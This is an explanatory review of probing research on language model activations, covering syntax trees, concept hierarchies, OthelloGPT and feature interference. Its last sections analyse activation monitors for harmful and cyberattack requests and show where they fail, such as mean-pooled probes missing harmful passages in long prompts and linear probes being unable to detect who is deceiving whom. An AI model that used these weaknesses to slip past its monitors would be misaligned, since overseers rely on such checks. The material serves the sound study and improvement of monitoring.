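Researchers have looked for trees in a language model's activations much more often than for whole causal graphs or preference orderings, which they have rarely tried to find. They started with the grammar of sentences, for which linguists have drawn the correct trees by hand.

### A probe for sentence structure

In a dependency parse, the words of a sentence are the nodes of a tree, and an edge joins each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its parse, "was" is one edge away from its subject, "chef", but four edges away from "store", the word right before it. A reader who ignored the tree might think the store was out of food.

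Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the activations of BERT and ELMo, two early language models, reproduce such distances. Neither model had seen parse trees in training. Their structural probe is a distance readout in which the squared distance between two words predicts the number of edges between them. Training looks for the matrix B that minimises

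Σ (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | D(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |,

where the first sum runs over sentences, n is the number of words in the sentence, h_i is the activation for word i, and D(i, j) is the distance between words i and j in the parse tree. The same B has to work for every sentence. A second matrix, trained separately, predicts each word's depth from the squared length ‖Bh_i‖². Depth supplies the direction of an edge, because the deeper word depends on the other one.

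The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed newspaper text. To turn predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each test sentence with the edges that had the smallest total length, then counted how many edges were correct. They also calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true distances for sentences of 5 to 50 words.

| Input to the probe | Correct edges | Rank correlation of distances | Correct root |
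|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Word order only | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| Weighted averages of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Untrained network applied to word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

The first four rows are baselines. The untrained network is the most demanding, because it combines information from the whole sentence as ELMo does but has learned nothing about language. BERT's lead of 23 percentage points over the untrained network therefore reflects what BERT learned in training.

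Although BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions, the probe's accuracy stopped rising once B had 64 to 128 rows. An exact squared embedding of a 50-word sentence takes only 49 dimensions, so a space of this size can hold an exact copy of each tree.

### How exact are the trees?

In the exact squared embedding, the edges are perpendicular to each other and all have length 1. Coenen and colleagues measured the edges in BERT-large after applying the structural probe. The edges' average squared length varied with the grammatical relation, from about 1.2 for a verb and its particle (as in "give up") to about 2.5 for a verb and its passive auxiliary (as in "was seen"). Prepositions were closer than expected to the words they relate to.

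Squared distances can still form a tree when the edges have unequal squared lengths, as long as those squared lengths add up along every path. But unequal edges distort graph distance, in which every edge counts as 1. If a sentence has edges of squared length 1.2 and 2.5, its distortion is at least 2.5/1.2, or about 2.1.

The wrong edges point to a similar figure. As with causal graphs, a distortion below 2 is enough to find every edge, so any sentence with a wrong edge has a distortion of at least 2. With 82.5% of edges correct, a 20-word sentence has more than three wrong edges on average. If errors were independent, only about 3% of such sentences would have none, so a distortion of 2 or more is probably normal for sentences of this length. (Another B might do better, because the probe's training minimises the average error and not the worst one.)

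*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether syntax trees fit better in a curved space, using a probe that maps activations into a 64-dimensional hyperbolic space. On layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe recovered 85.9% of the trees' edges, while a Euclidean probe recovered 81.7%. On a smaller version of BERT, its advantage was larger for longer sentences. The hyperbolic probe did no better than the Euclidean one on word vectors without context or on word order alone, which suggests that it was not simply a more powerful parser.

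Chen and colleagues suggest that the geometry of syntax in BERT may not be Euclidean. Their hyperbolic probe scored higher than the Euclidean one, but a shortage of Euclidean dimensions cannot explain the difference. In 64 dimensions, the words of any tree with up to 65 words can be placed so that the squared distances between them equal their distances in the tree. The higher score also doesn't show what a linear readout could recover.

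### Edges or distances?

A probe can be good at finding edges and poor at predicting distances. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix B but trained it as a parser. Their loss is the total edge length of the correct tree minus that of the shortest tree connecting the same words. On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, the parser found more correct edges than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. But the structural probe's distances had a higher rank correlation with the true ones in all nine languages.

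Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend counting edges, the standard measure in parsing research, and ask anyone who proposes a new measure to show why it matters. Distances matter for the geometry of activations, and counting edges doesn't measure them, because a parser can get every edge right just by placing connected words closer together than other words. Suppose 11 words form a chain, with a squared distance of 1 between neighbours and 1.5 between all other pairs. Points with these distances exist, and the shortest tree that connects them has every edge right. But the ends of the chain are 10 edges apart and their squared distance is only 1.5, so the distortion is 10/1.5, or about 6.7.

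The correlation of 0.86 for BERT-large is therefore better evidence of tree-like geometry than its edge accuracy of 82.5%. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so it would be the same for plain and squared distance. Hewitt and Manning's probes consistently worked better when trained with squared distance, which is the evidence for preferring it.

### Adding the direction and type of each relation

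Distance does not show whether the cat chases the mouse or the mouse chases the cat. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore also used the direction of the difference vector B(h_i − h_j). They trained the matrix B of their "polar probe" to make squared distances match the parse tree, as before. They also trained it to make the difference vectors of two edges parallel if the edges have the same grammatical type, such as verb and subject, and perpendicular otherwise. Reversing an edge reverses its vector, so the vector's direction shows which word depends on the other.

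The polar probe was tested on English web text. One score measured how well the angle between two edges shows whether they have the same type, with chance at 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and the original activations 80%. A polar probe trained on a randomly initialised model scored 50%, so the probe could not create this structure by itself. At layer 16, the polar probe got the edge, its direction and its type all correct for 70.2% of relations in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

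The probe cannot represent both dependency types and tree distances exactly when a word has two dependents of the same type. In "small red car", both adjectives depend on "car" in the same way. If both edges have length 1 and point in the same direction, the adjectives are at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree. Each edge can instead combine a part shared with other edges of its type and a part of its own. If these parts are all perpendicular to one another and equally long, the squared distance between the adjectives is 1 when it should be 2.

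### Do better trees go with better grammar?

A probe can recover information that the model does not use. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* whether models whose parse trees can be recovered more accurately are also better at grammar. They trained structural probes and two related types of probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

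The structural probe's scores explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The scores also did not predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement, which depends directly on the tree. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant correlation was for the agreement of words such as "herself" with what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues consider this result probably spurious, because the scores of a control probe that had learned only about word meanings could also correlate strongly with accuracy on part of this task. For some difficult sentence pairs, they also checked whether the probe found the edge that matters most. This matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40–60% of the time.

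This is evidence against using probe scores to compare models. It is weaker evidence that models ignore the trees, because the models' overall accuracies ranged only from roughly 78% to 86%, which left little variation to explain. A more direct test would be to change the tree in a model's activations and observe its output.

### Do child concepts add a perpendicular part?

Unlike syntax trees, which change from sentence to sentence, a taxonomy is fixed knowledge. In their 2024 paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues derive a geometry for taxonomies from what a steering vector should do. A vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of bird and mammal words. It must therefore have the same inner product with every animal word's vector. With a suitable origin, its inner product with every other word's vector is zero.

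If we think of a concept's vector as an average over its words, the geometry follows. Every bird is an animal, so the vectors for "bird" and "animal" have the same inner product with the vector for "animal". Hence

(v_bird − v_animal) · v_animal = 0.

The child's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part. The orthogonal-edge embedding has the same property, but Park and colleagues make a weaker claim, which allows the perpendicular parts to have different lengths. It also places sibling concepts at the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle, that need not be regular, so the distances between siblings can vary. They tested the predictions on 957 WordNet concepts, using the output word vectors of Google's Gemma model, and found that the geometry matched the hierarchy.

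*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that almost any set of categories would pass these tests. The post repeats them with five categories of unrelated words, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and finds the same perpendicular vectors and simplices. Words for joy are also nearly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although we would expect them to point in the opposite direction. Even random word vectors from an untrained model give the same pattern.

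The explanation starts with whitening, a change of coordinates that Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Whitening gives the word vectors equal variance in every direction, and with at least as many dimensions as words it can make them exactly perpendicular. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and let v_S be the average for a category S of s words. If T is any group of t words from S, then

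v_T · v_S = t/(t·s) = 1/s = v_S · v_S,

so v_T − v_S is perpendicular to v_S. This holds for completely arbitrary groups. In the post's example, the letters a, b and c are "bleggs" and the letter a is the only "lant", and the vectors for these invented categories satisfy the rule exactly.

Gemma has more words than dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly perpendicular, as random directions in high-dimensional spaces are. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of about 88.7 degrees even between random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions. The simplices are no more informative than the near-perpendicular angles, because any set of affinely independent points forms a simplex.

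A reader commenting on the post questions what one of the original plots could show, because the words for mammals help define both the "animal" axis and the "mammal" axis and so score highly on both by construction. The same is true of the random categories. The discussion contains no reply from Park and colleagues. The objection shows that perpendicular vectors are poor evidence for a hierarchy, but not that their geometry is wrong. Better evidence would be a pattern that random word vectors do not have.

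### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, predict such a pattern from how often words appear near each other in text. They start with word2vec, a simple method for learning word vectors. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two word2vec vectors measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Nava and Wyart found that, on average, this quantity falls roughly exponentially with the words' distance in WordNet. They therefore model the inner product of the vectors for two words at tree distance D as f(D), where f is positive and decreasing.

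For example, suppose organism has the children plant and animal, plant has the children flower and tree, and animal has the children bird and fish. Every other word is equally far from bird and fish. If we give bird a weight of 1, fish a weight of −1 and all other words a weight of 0, the weighted inner products of bird and fish with any other word cancel. These weights therefore form an eigenvector of the matrix of inner products, with eigenvalue f(0) − f(2).

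Another eigenvector separates plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish. Its eigenvalue is at least as large, because the words in each branch reinforce each other. For their organism taxonomy, Nava and Wyart fitted f(D) = 1.967·e^(−1.235D). In the seven-word tree, this gives eigenvalues of 2.71 for the plant–animal split and 1.80 for the bird–fish split.

Word vectors vary more along directions with larger eigenvalues. The directions of greatest variation, called principal components, should therefore separate large branches first and smaller ones later, except that the first component depends only on depth. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for complete binary trees of any depth.

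The prediction was tested on thousands of 15-word binary trees from WordNet. In both word2vec and Gemma 2B's output word vectors, the leading principal components matched the predicted ones much better than when the words were shuffled. Random word vectors would not show this match, so Gemma's vectors contain information about the hierarchy.

The same model of word counts also reproduces the finding by Park and colleagues that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. In the model, the two are not exactly perpendicular even without noise. Nava and Wyart also compared each child with a random parent and found an angle clearly different from 90 degrees. But this comparison does not answer the objection about random categories. If two categories of equal size share no words, and all word vectors are perpendicular, the cosine between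 v_T − v_S and v_S is −0.71. The comparison would therefore distinguish true parents from random ones even if the word vectors were random, so the order of the principal components is stronger evidence.

Word2vec's training only fits how often pairs of words occur together, without reference to categories or which ones contain others. An approximate hierarchy appears because related words occur together more often. A language model also has to learn these frequencies, so it can acquire the same geometry without developing a mechanism for hierarchies. The model could still have such a mechanism, and it could still use the geometry.

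Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared how 23 models represent concepts and report that co-occurrence statistics do not fully explain the similarities between the models' representations. They also found that context moves each concept by a different amount and in a different direction. They did not test whether the concepts form a hierarchy, so their findings do not contradict Nava and Wyart's result.

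The model by Nava and Wyart also shows how far the original word vectors are from copying the tree exactly. The squared distance between two words D edges apart is 2f(0) − 2f(D). With the fitted values, this is 2.79 for one edge, 3.60 for two and 3.93 for six. In a complete binary tree with 15 words, the distortion of the squared distances is therefore about 4.3. Because the model's word vectors are affinely independent, a linear map could correct this distortion by stretching mainly the directions that separate large branches. The order of the distances is correct even without the map.

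### Reading and changing an item's parent

Output word vectors cover only single tokens, and they are the same in every context. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) instead studied the middle layers of four open models, using names such as "Babe Ruth" that take up several tokens. They used five trees, for locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics, with three or four levels below the root. The largest has almost 28,000 places below 263 countries and territories. They kept only items whose parents the model could already identify in a multiple-choice test.

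Given a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", the model's activation for "Tokyo" at one layer influences its activation for "Japan" at a later layer, and the researchers approximate this influence by a linear map. Inverting the map gives each possible parent a vector in the space of its children's activations. The method predicts the parent whose vector has the largest inner product with the child's activation, so it reads out one direction for each possible parent. To test whether the method generalises, the researchers learned the maps from some branches of a tree and tested them on others. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

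In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the correct parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier and 40% for a method that averages the activations of each parent's children. Across the four models, average accuracy was 74% to 84%. It fell to 0.7% to 1.8% when the researchers shuffled the parents of the test items within the same level, so the method recovers individual parents, not only an item's level in the tree.

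Steering was less successful. The researchers subtracted the old parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and added the new parent's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random vectors of the same length. This is a lenient standard because a third option can still be the most likely answer. The new parent was the model's top choice in 31.1% of cases after the change, up from 1.0% before it.

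The results also varied widely between models and domains. Each cell in the following table gives the readout accuracy and then the steering success rate, for items covered by all four models' knowledge.

| Model | Locations | Topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 69% / 14% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% | 90% / 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 53% / 12% | 88% / 64% | 96% / 52% | 75% / 53% |
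| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 62% / 19% | 92% / 46% | 98% / 52% | 81% / 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 58% / 12% | 85% / 25% | 90% / 46% | 80% / 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, for example, the readout identified an organism's parent 80% of the time, but steering with the same vectors worked in only 12% of cases, so these vectors have little control over the model's output.

### One rule or many?

A linear representation of a whole taxonomy requires one rule for all its relations, but Sakata and colleagues got their best results with a separate map for each domain and level, 12 in total.

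| Maps for Llama 3.1 8B | Number of maps | Correct parent | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 1 | 66% | 36% |
| One per level | 3 | 69% | 38% |
| One per domain | 5 | 72% | 51% |
| One per domain and level | 12 | 75% | 56% |

A single map still identifies most parents, so some of the information has the same form in every domain. Steering depends much more on the domain. A map from one domain often still identified parents in another, but steering with it was much less effective and almost never worked for some pairs of domains.

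The separate readouts can also contradict each other. For example, they correctly place the dolphin among the cetaceans but also classify it as a fish, and they place the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. An exact embedding of the whole tree would rule out such contradictions, because every item below a category would also carry the features of that category's ancestors.

Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own low-dimensional subspace. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy and steering were best when the inverted maps kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. Subspaces from different domains overlapped less than those within a domain. But random subspaces of this size also overlap very little, so the failure of steering between domains is stronger evidence of separation. The separation cannot be complete for every domain, because the model's 4,096 dimensions have room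 for at most 27 perpendicular subspaces of at least 150 dimensions each.

The domains do resemble one another in shape. The researchers compared the sets of parent vectors by placing a ball around each point and recording how clusters merge and loops appear as the balls grow. The difference averaged 1.88 between pairs of the five domains, and 4.87 between a domain and a comparison set of random vectors or ordinary text. This method does not measure whether an item is close to its own parent, so it cannot show that the shared shape is a tree.

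Changing an item's direct parent also affected the model's answers about higher ancestors. After the researchers moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. When they moved places to a different continent, the model ranked the new country higher in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. When the old and new countries shared a region or continent, that shared region or continent remained the model's top answer 85% of the time.

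We would expect such effects if positions are sums of steps, as in the orthogonal-edge embedding. France's position then includes the step for Europe, so moving Tokyo from Japan to France also changes its continent. But a clean move within one tree would change the country and continent together, and the continent changed in 63% of cases while the country changed in only 30%. At least 33% of the places therefore moved to the new continent without moving to the new country.

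### How close are these trees to the theoretical limit?

None of these experiments measured distortion, so they do not show how close the models come to the theoretical minimum. Since squared distances can represent trees exactly, geometry cannot explain any of the structural probe's errors on sentences of up to 50 words. The errors must come from BERT's activations, how the researchers trained the probe, or differences between BERT's grammar and the linguists'. The probe already predicts the distance between every pair of words, so calculating each sentence's distortion would need no new experiment.

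The evidence for a squared-distance readout is strongest for parse trees. For taxonomies, Nava and Wyart cite a 2026 study by Orhan and colleagues in which linear maps of language model activations recover distances in WordNet. The evidence for direction readouts is good for taxonomies with three or four levels and a few hundred categories, if the readout is allowed to differ between domains and levels. These taxonomies have far fewer than the 20 levels at which random errors start to matter for long distances in a few thousand dimensions.

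A dot-product readout of containment should work for any two concepts, however many levels separate them. Sakata and colleagues come closest to testing one, but they gave the readout the item's level and used it only to choose among possible parents, so they did not test whether it could reject an item that belongs to none of them. Their study and Nava and Wyart's both used trees in which each item has only one parent. So no experiment has tested whether a language model's activations represent taxonomies with several parents per item, which even squared distance cannot always fit exactly.

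## What do the limits mean for linear probes and activation monitors?

A linear probe may fail to find a concept for several reasons. The model may lack the concept or encode it nonlinearly. The concept may be a relation, which a probe on a single activation can miss. The probe's labels may also divide the cases differently from the model's features.

### What a failed probe shows

Linear probes did poorly on OthelloGPT because of the labels they were trained to predict. OthelloGPT is a small transformer with 512 dimensions that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given any information about the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board position from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

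Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels for each square. They replaced black, white and empty with "mine" (a piece of the player to move), "yours" (a piece of the opponent) and empty.

| Method | Accuracy, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
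| Guessing each square's most common state at that move | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white and empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white and empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours and empty | 91–99.6% |

Both linear results can be true of the same activations. Let p be 1 if a piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black exactly when p·t = 1. Suppose the network stores p and t along perpendicular directions. Black pieces are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The midpoint of each pair is the origin. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so no threshold can put both black points on one side and both white points on the other. A quadratic readout, which can multiply p by t, gets the colour right every time.

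*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whose turn it is depends on the length of the input, and that the rules for legal moves refer only to the current player's pieces and the opponent's. The network therefore has little need to represent whether a piece is black or white.

The 75% figure fits this explanation. Slightly more than half of the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece would score about 73%. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time, as early as the first layer.

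When a nonlinear probe succeeds and the same probe fails on an untrained network, the information is present in the activations, but a different choice of labels might make it linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and Newton's law makes the second description more natural. The same choice arises with trees, which fit exactly only when the readout uses squared distance.

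### What a successful probe shows

With enough dimensions, a direction readout can fit any labels, so accuracy on the training examples is almost no evidence that the information is present. Accuracy on new examples is much better evidence, but it does not single out one direction. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests trained on 100 examples per class. At every strength of regularisation, they ranked held-out harmful examples above harmless ones almost perfectly. The most strongly regularised probe was practically identical to the difference between the two class averages, and the others ranked the examples equally well, so the data could not determine which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

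The best probe for a feature can point in a different direction from the vector that the model adds to represent it. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation when a text mentions cats and (1, 1) when the text is happy. The probe (1, −1) scores 1 for cats and 0 for happiness, so it detects cats perfectly, although it is at 45 degrees to the vector for cats. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature's probe and its vector can even be nearly perpendicular. But if neither can be longer than 1, they must point in almost the same direction for the probe to recover the feature accurately.

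Nanda and colleagues showed that OthelloGPT uses its board representation by adding the probes' vectors to the network's activations. When they changed the owner of a piece this way, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged.

Even so, the board representation does not explain all of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes can read the whole board. It may use a simpler method when few squares are empty. Syntax trees in language models are a less favourable case for probes, because how accurately a probe recovers the trees hardly predicts the model's grammatical skill.

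### Interference between features

A probe for one feature must also ignore every other feature in the same activation. This is already difficult when five features share a plane, with their vectors 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. The activation is the sum of the vectors for the features a text has.

If each text has only one feature, a feature's own vector is a perfect probe for it. The probe scores 1 when the feature is present and 0.31 or −0.81 when another feature is, so a threshold of ½ works. If a text has two features, the same threshold can fail. The probe for feature 1 misses it when features 1 and 3 are present, because the score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and gives a false alarm when features 2 and 5 are present, because the score is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

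No other linear probe can separate the activations that contain feature 1 from those that don't. The activation is (0.19, 0.59) for features 1 and 3 and (0.19, −0.59) for features 1 and 4, so the point (0.19, 0) is halfway between two activations that contain feature 1. That point also lies between (0, 0), where no feature is present, and (0.62, 0), where features 2 and 5 are present. A linear probe's score at (0.19, 0) would therefore have to be both above and below the threshold. A nonlinear readout can still identify the features by looking up the activation, because all 16 combinations of at most two features give different activations.

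In general, suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one text. Write z_i for the strength of feature i, a_i for its vector and b_i for its probe. The activation is x = Σ z_i a_i, and the probe's score is

b_i·x = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j).

The last sum is the interference from other features. The theorems in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* say how many dimensions are enough to keep it small for every combination of k features:

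- A nonlinear readout can recover all the features exactly in a number of dimensions of order k·log(m/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals with few nonzero entries. The readout finds all the sets of strengths that would produce the activation and picks the one with the smallest total size.
- Linear probes can recover every feature to within an error ε in a number of dimensions of order k²·log(m)/ε². For a fixed ε, they need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions.

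The lower bound for linear probes also holds if the features are yes-or-no and each probe has its own threshold. Passing a probe's score through an increasing function, as the next layer of a network might, does not avoid the bound either.

The factor k² arises because interference can accumulate. If the features have random vectors of length 1, and each vector is its own probe, the chance that a given pair has an inner product larger than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). With d = 4·ln(m)/μ² dimensions, some choice of vectors keeps all pairs below μ. In the worst case, k features all push a probe's score the same way, for a total of up to kμ. A threshold of ½ therefore works if μ = 1/(2k), which gives

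d = 16k²·ln m.

Garg and colleagues show that no choice of vectors can do much better. They consider the matrix of all inner products b_i·a_j, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. Alon proved that such a matrix must have some sizeable off-diagonal entries if its rank is low. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features therefore contains at least one pair with interference above ε/k. Some feature must then interfere this strongly with at least 2k others, because otherwise we could pick a group that size with no interfering pair. At least k of these 2k push the score in the same direction, and a text with exactly those k features produces an error of more than ε. A nonlinear readout can avoid this error because it can detect which other features are present and correct for them.

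With 4,096 dimensions, the formula d = 16k²·ln m allows e^(256/k²) features. This is about 10^111 features if each text has only one, 8.9 million if it has up to four, and 28,000 if it has up to five. With six it is about 1,200, which is worse than giving each of 4,096 features its own axis. The number of features can thus be exponential in the dimension, but only if very few are present at once. (These numbers come from the simplest construction, and a better one could allow somewhat more.)

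### Typical combinations

The requirement that probes work for every combination of features is very strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one combination, chosen before the random vectors are drawn. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k. Without other noise, all m probes are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

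d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

For a million features, an error below ½ and a 99% chance of success, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Features present at once | Dimensions for every combination | Dimensions for a given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,540 | 610 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 26 | 149,000 | 3,980 |
| 50 | 553,000 | 7,650 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a typical set of eight features shifts the score of a probe for an absent feature by about √(8/4,096), or 0.04. But among a million random features, the eight that most raise a typical probe's score together raise it by about 0.56, which is above the threshold. So a probe that is reliable on ordinary text can still fail on an unusual combination of features.

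Vompa simulated up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, a normal approximation predicted their frequency well. But the theorem assumes that feature vectors point in random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative. Features in real text often occur together, so a model might give "Christmas" and "December" similar vectors, since each would then make the other easier to detect. This overlap would make "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly.

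Hierarchies make k large, because an item at depth 20 has all 20 of its categories as features. But a taxonomy allows only one combination of categories per item, and these combinations are a tiny share of all possible sets of 20. This is why 4,096 random dimensions were enough to probe for every category in a hierarchy the size of WordNet.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) tests whether models build activations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are present at once. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a list of vectors and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. If the features exist, longer lists should keep the features found by shorter ones. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in a list of roughly 4,000 had a match in every longer list, up to 131,072 features. Lists learned from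 different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. The longest lists also recovered three hierarchies best at every level, including broad categories that had disappeared from medium-sized lists. These results support the assumption of a fixed set of features for a good part of what the models represent, but many features did not match.

### Single states and relations

Most activation monitors check for a property of a single state, such as whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Interference is the geometric limit that matters for these monitors. The limits on trees, causal graphs and rankings do not apply, because the monitors do not have to recover relations among many items.

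A linear probe cannot always tell who is misleading whom. Suppose a model represents the speaker and the listener in a text with one activation each, and neither activation depends on who the other person is. Alice misleads Bob but not Dan, and Carol misleads Dan but not Bob. If the probe scores each activation and adds the scores, the two deceptive pairs have the same combined total as the two honest pairs, because both totals include all four people's scores. The probe therefore cannot put both deceptive pairs above a threshold and both honest pairs below it. The same obstacle arises with the colour of Othello pieces.

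A dot-product readout needs at most n dimensions to represent any pattern of who misleads whom among n people. A monitor that must also report what each person is being misled about would need to score combinations of speaker, listener and topic.

Some nonlinear monitors have the same limitation as the linear probe. An attention probe takes a weighted average of scores over tokens, in which the weights are also learned. In the simplest version, a token with activation y_j has the weight exp(q·y_j) and the score v·y_j. The weighted average exceeds a threshold τ exactly when

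Σ_j exp(q·y_j)·(v·y_j − τ) > 0.

This is still a sum with one term per token, so the argument about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan applies unless the probe has several sets of weights, compares tokens with each other or keeps a memory of earlier tokens.

A language model can also do the comparison itself. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens, so the activation for "Bob" may already encode that Alice is misleading him. A linear probe on that activation alone could then detect the deception. The monitor comparisons below cover only harmful requests or assistance, so they do not show how well any design detects relations.

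### Linear and nonlinear monitors

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared probes on harmful and harmless prompts, using each prompt's activations averaged over its tokens. They trained a linear probe, a quadratic probe, small neural networks, and a degree-five polynomial that adds products of coordinates to the linear score. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, up to a maximum of 100.

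| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Neural network | Polynomial | Linear, on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 95.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 95.1 |

The best nonlinear probe beats the linear one by at most 1.5 points. All the probes score about 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set than on the validation data, which is a random part of the training set. The difference between the two datasets therefore affects the score far more than the choice of probe. However, the polynomial probe was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe for particular categories of harm on some models. Each extra degree requires 64 inner products instead of one, but Oldfield and colleagues kept the average computation only slightly above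 that of a linear probe by computing the higher degrees only for uncertain cases.

A monitor for long conversations must also combine the scores of many tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers six ways to do this, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score and the highest average over a sliding window. Kramár and colleagues found that this choice can matter more than whether each token's score is a linear function of its activations. They evaluated monitors with a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

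| Classifier for cyberattack requests | Weighted error | Missed in very long prompts | False alarms in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
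| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The probes in the first two rows learn their linear direction by the same method and differ only in how they combine scores. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, while a moving average detects the passage but raises many false alarms. The attention probe had almost the same trouble with long prompts as the first linear probe until it was trained on them, which took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. Sliding windows achieved nearly the same result without long training examples.

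These findings informed the probes that Google deployed for Gemini. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

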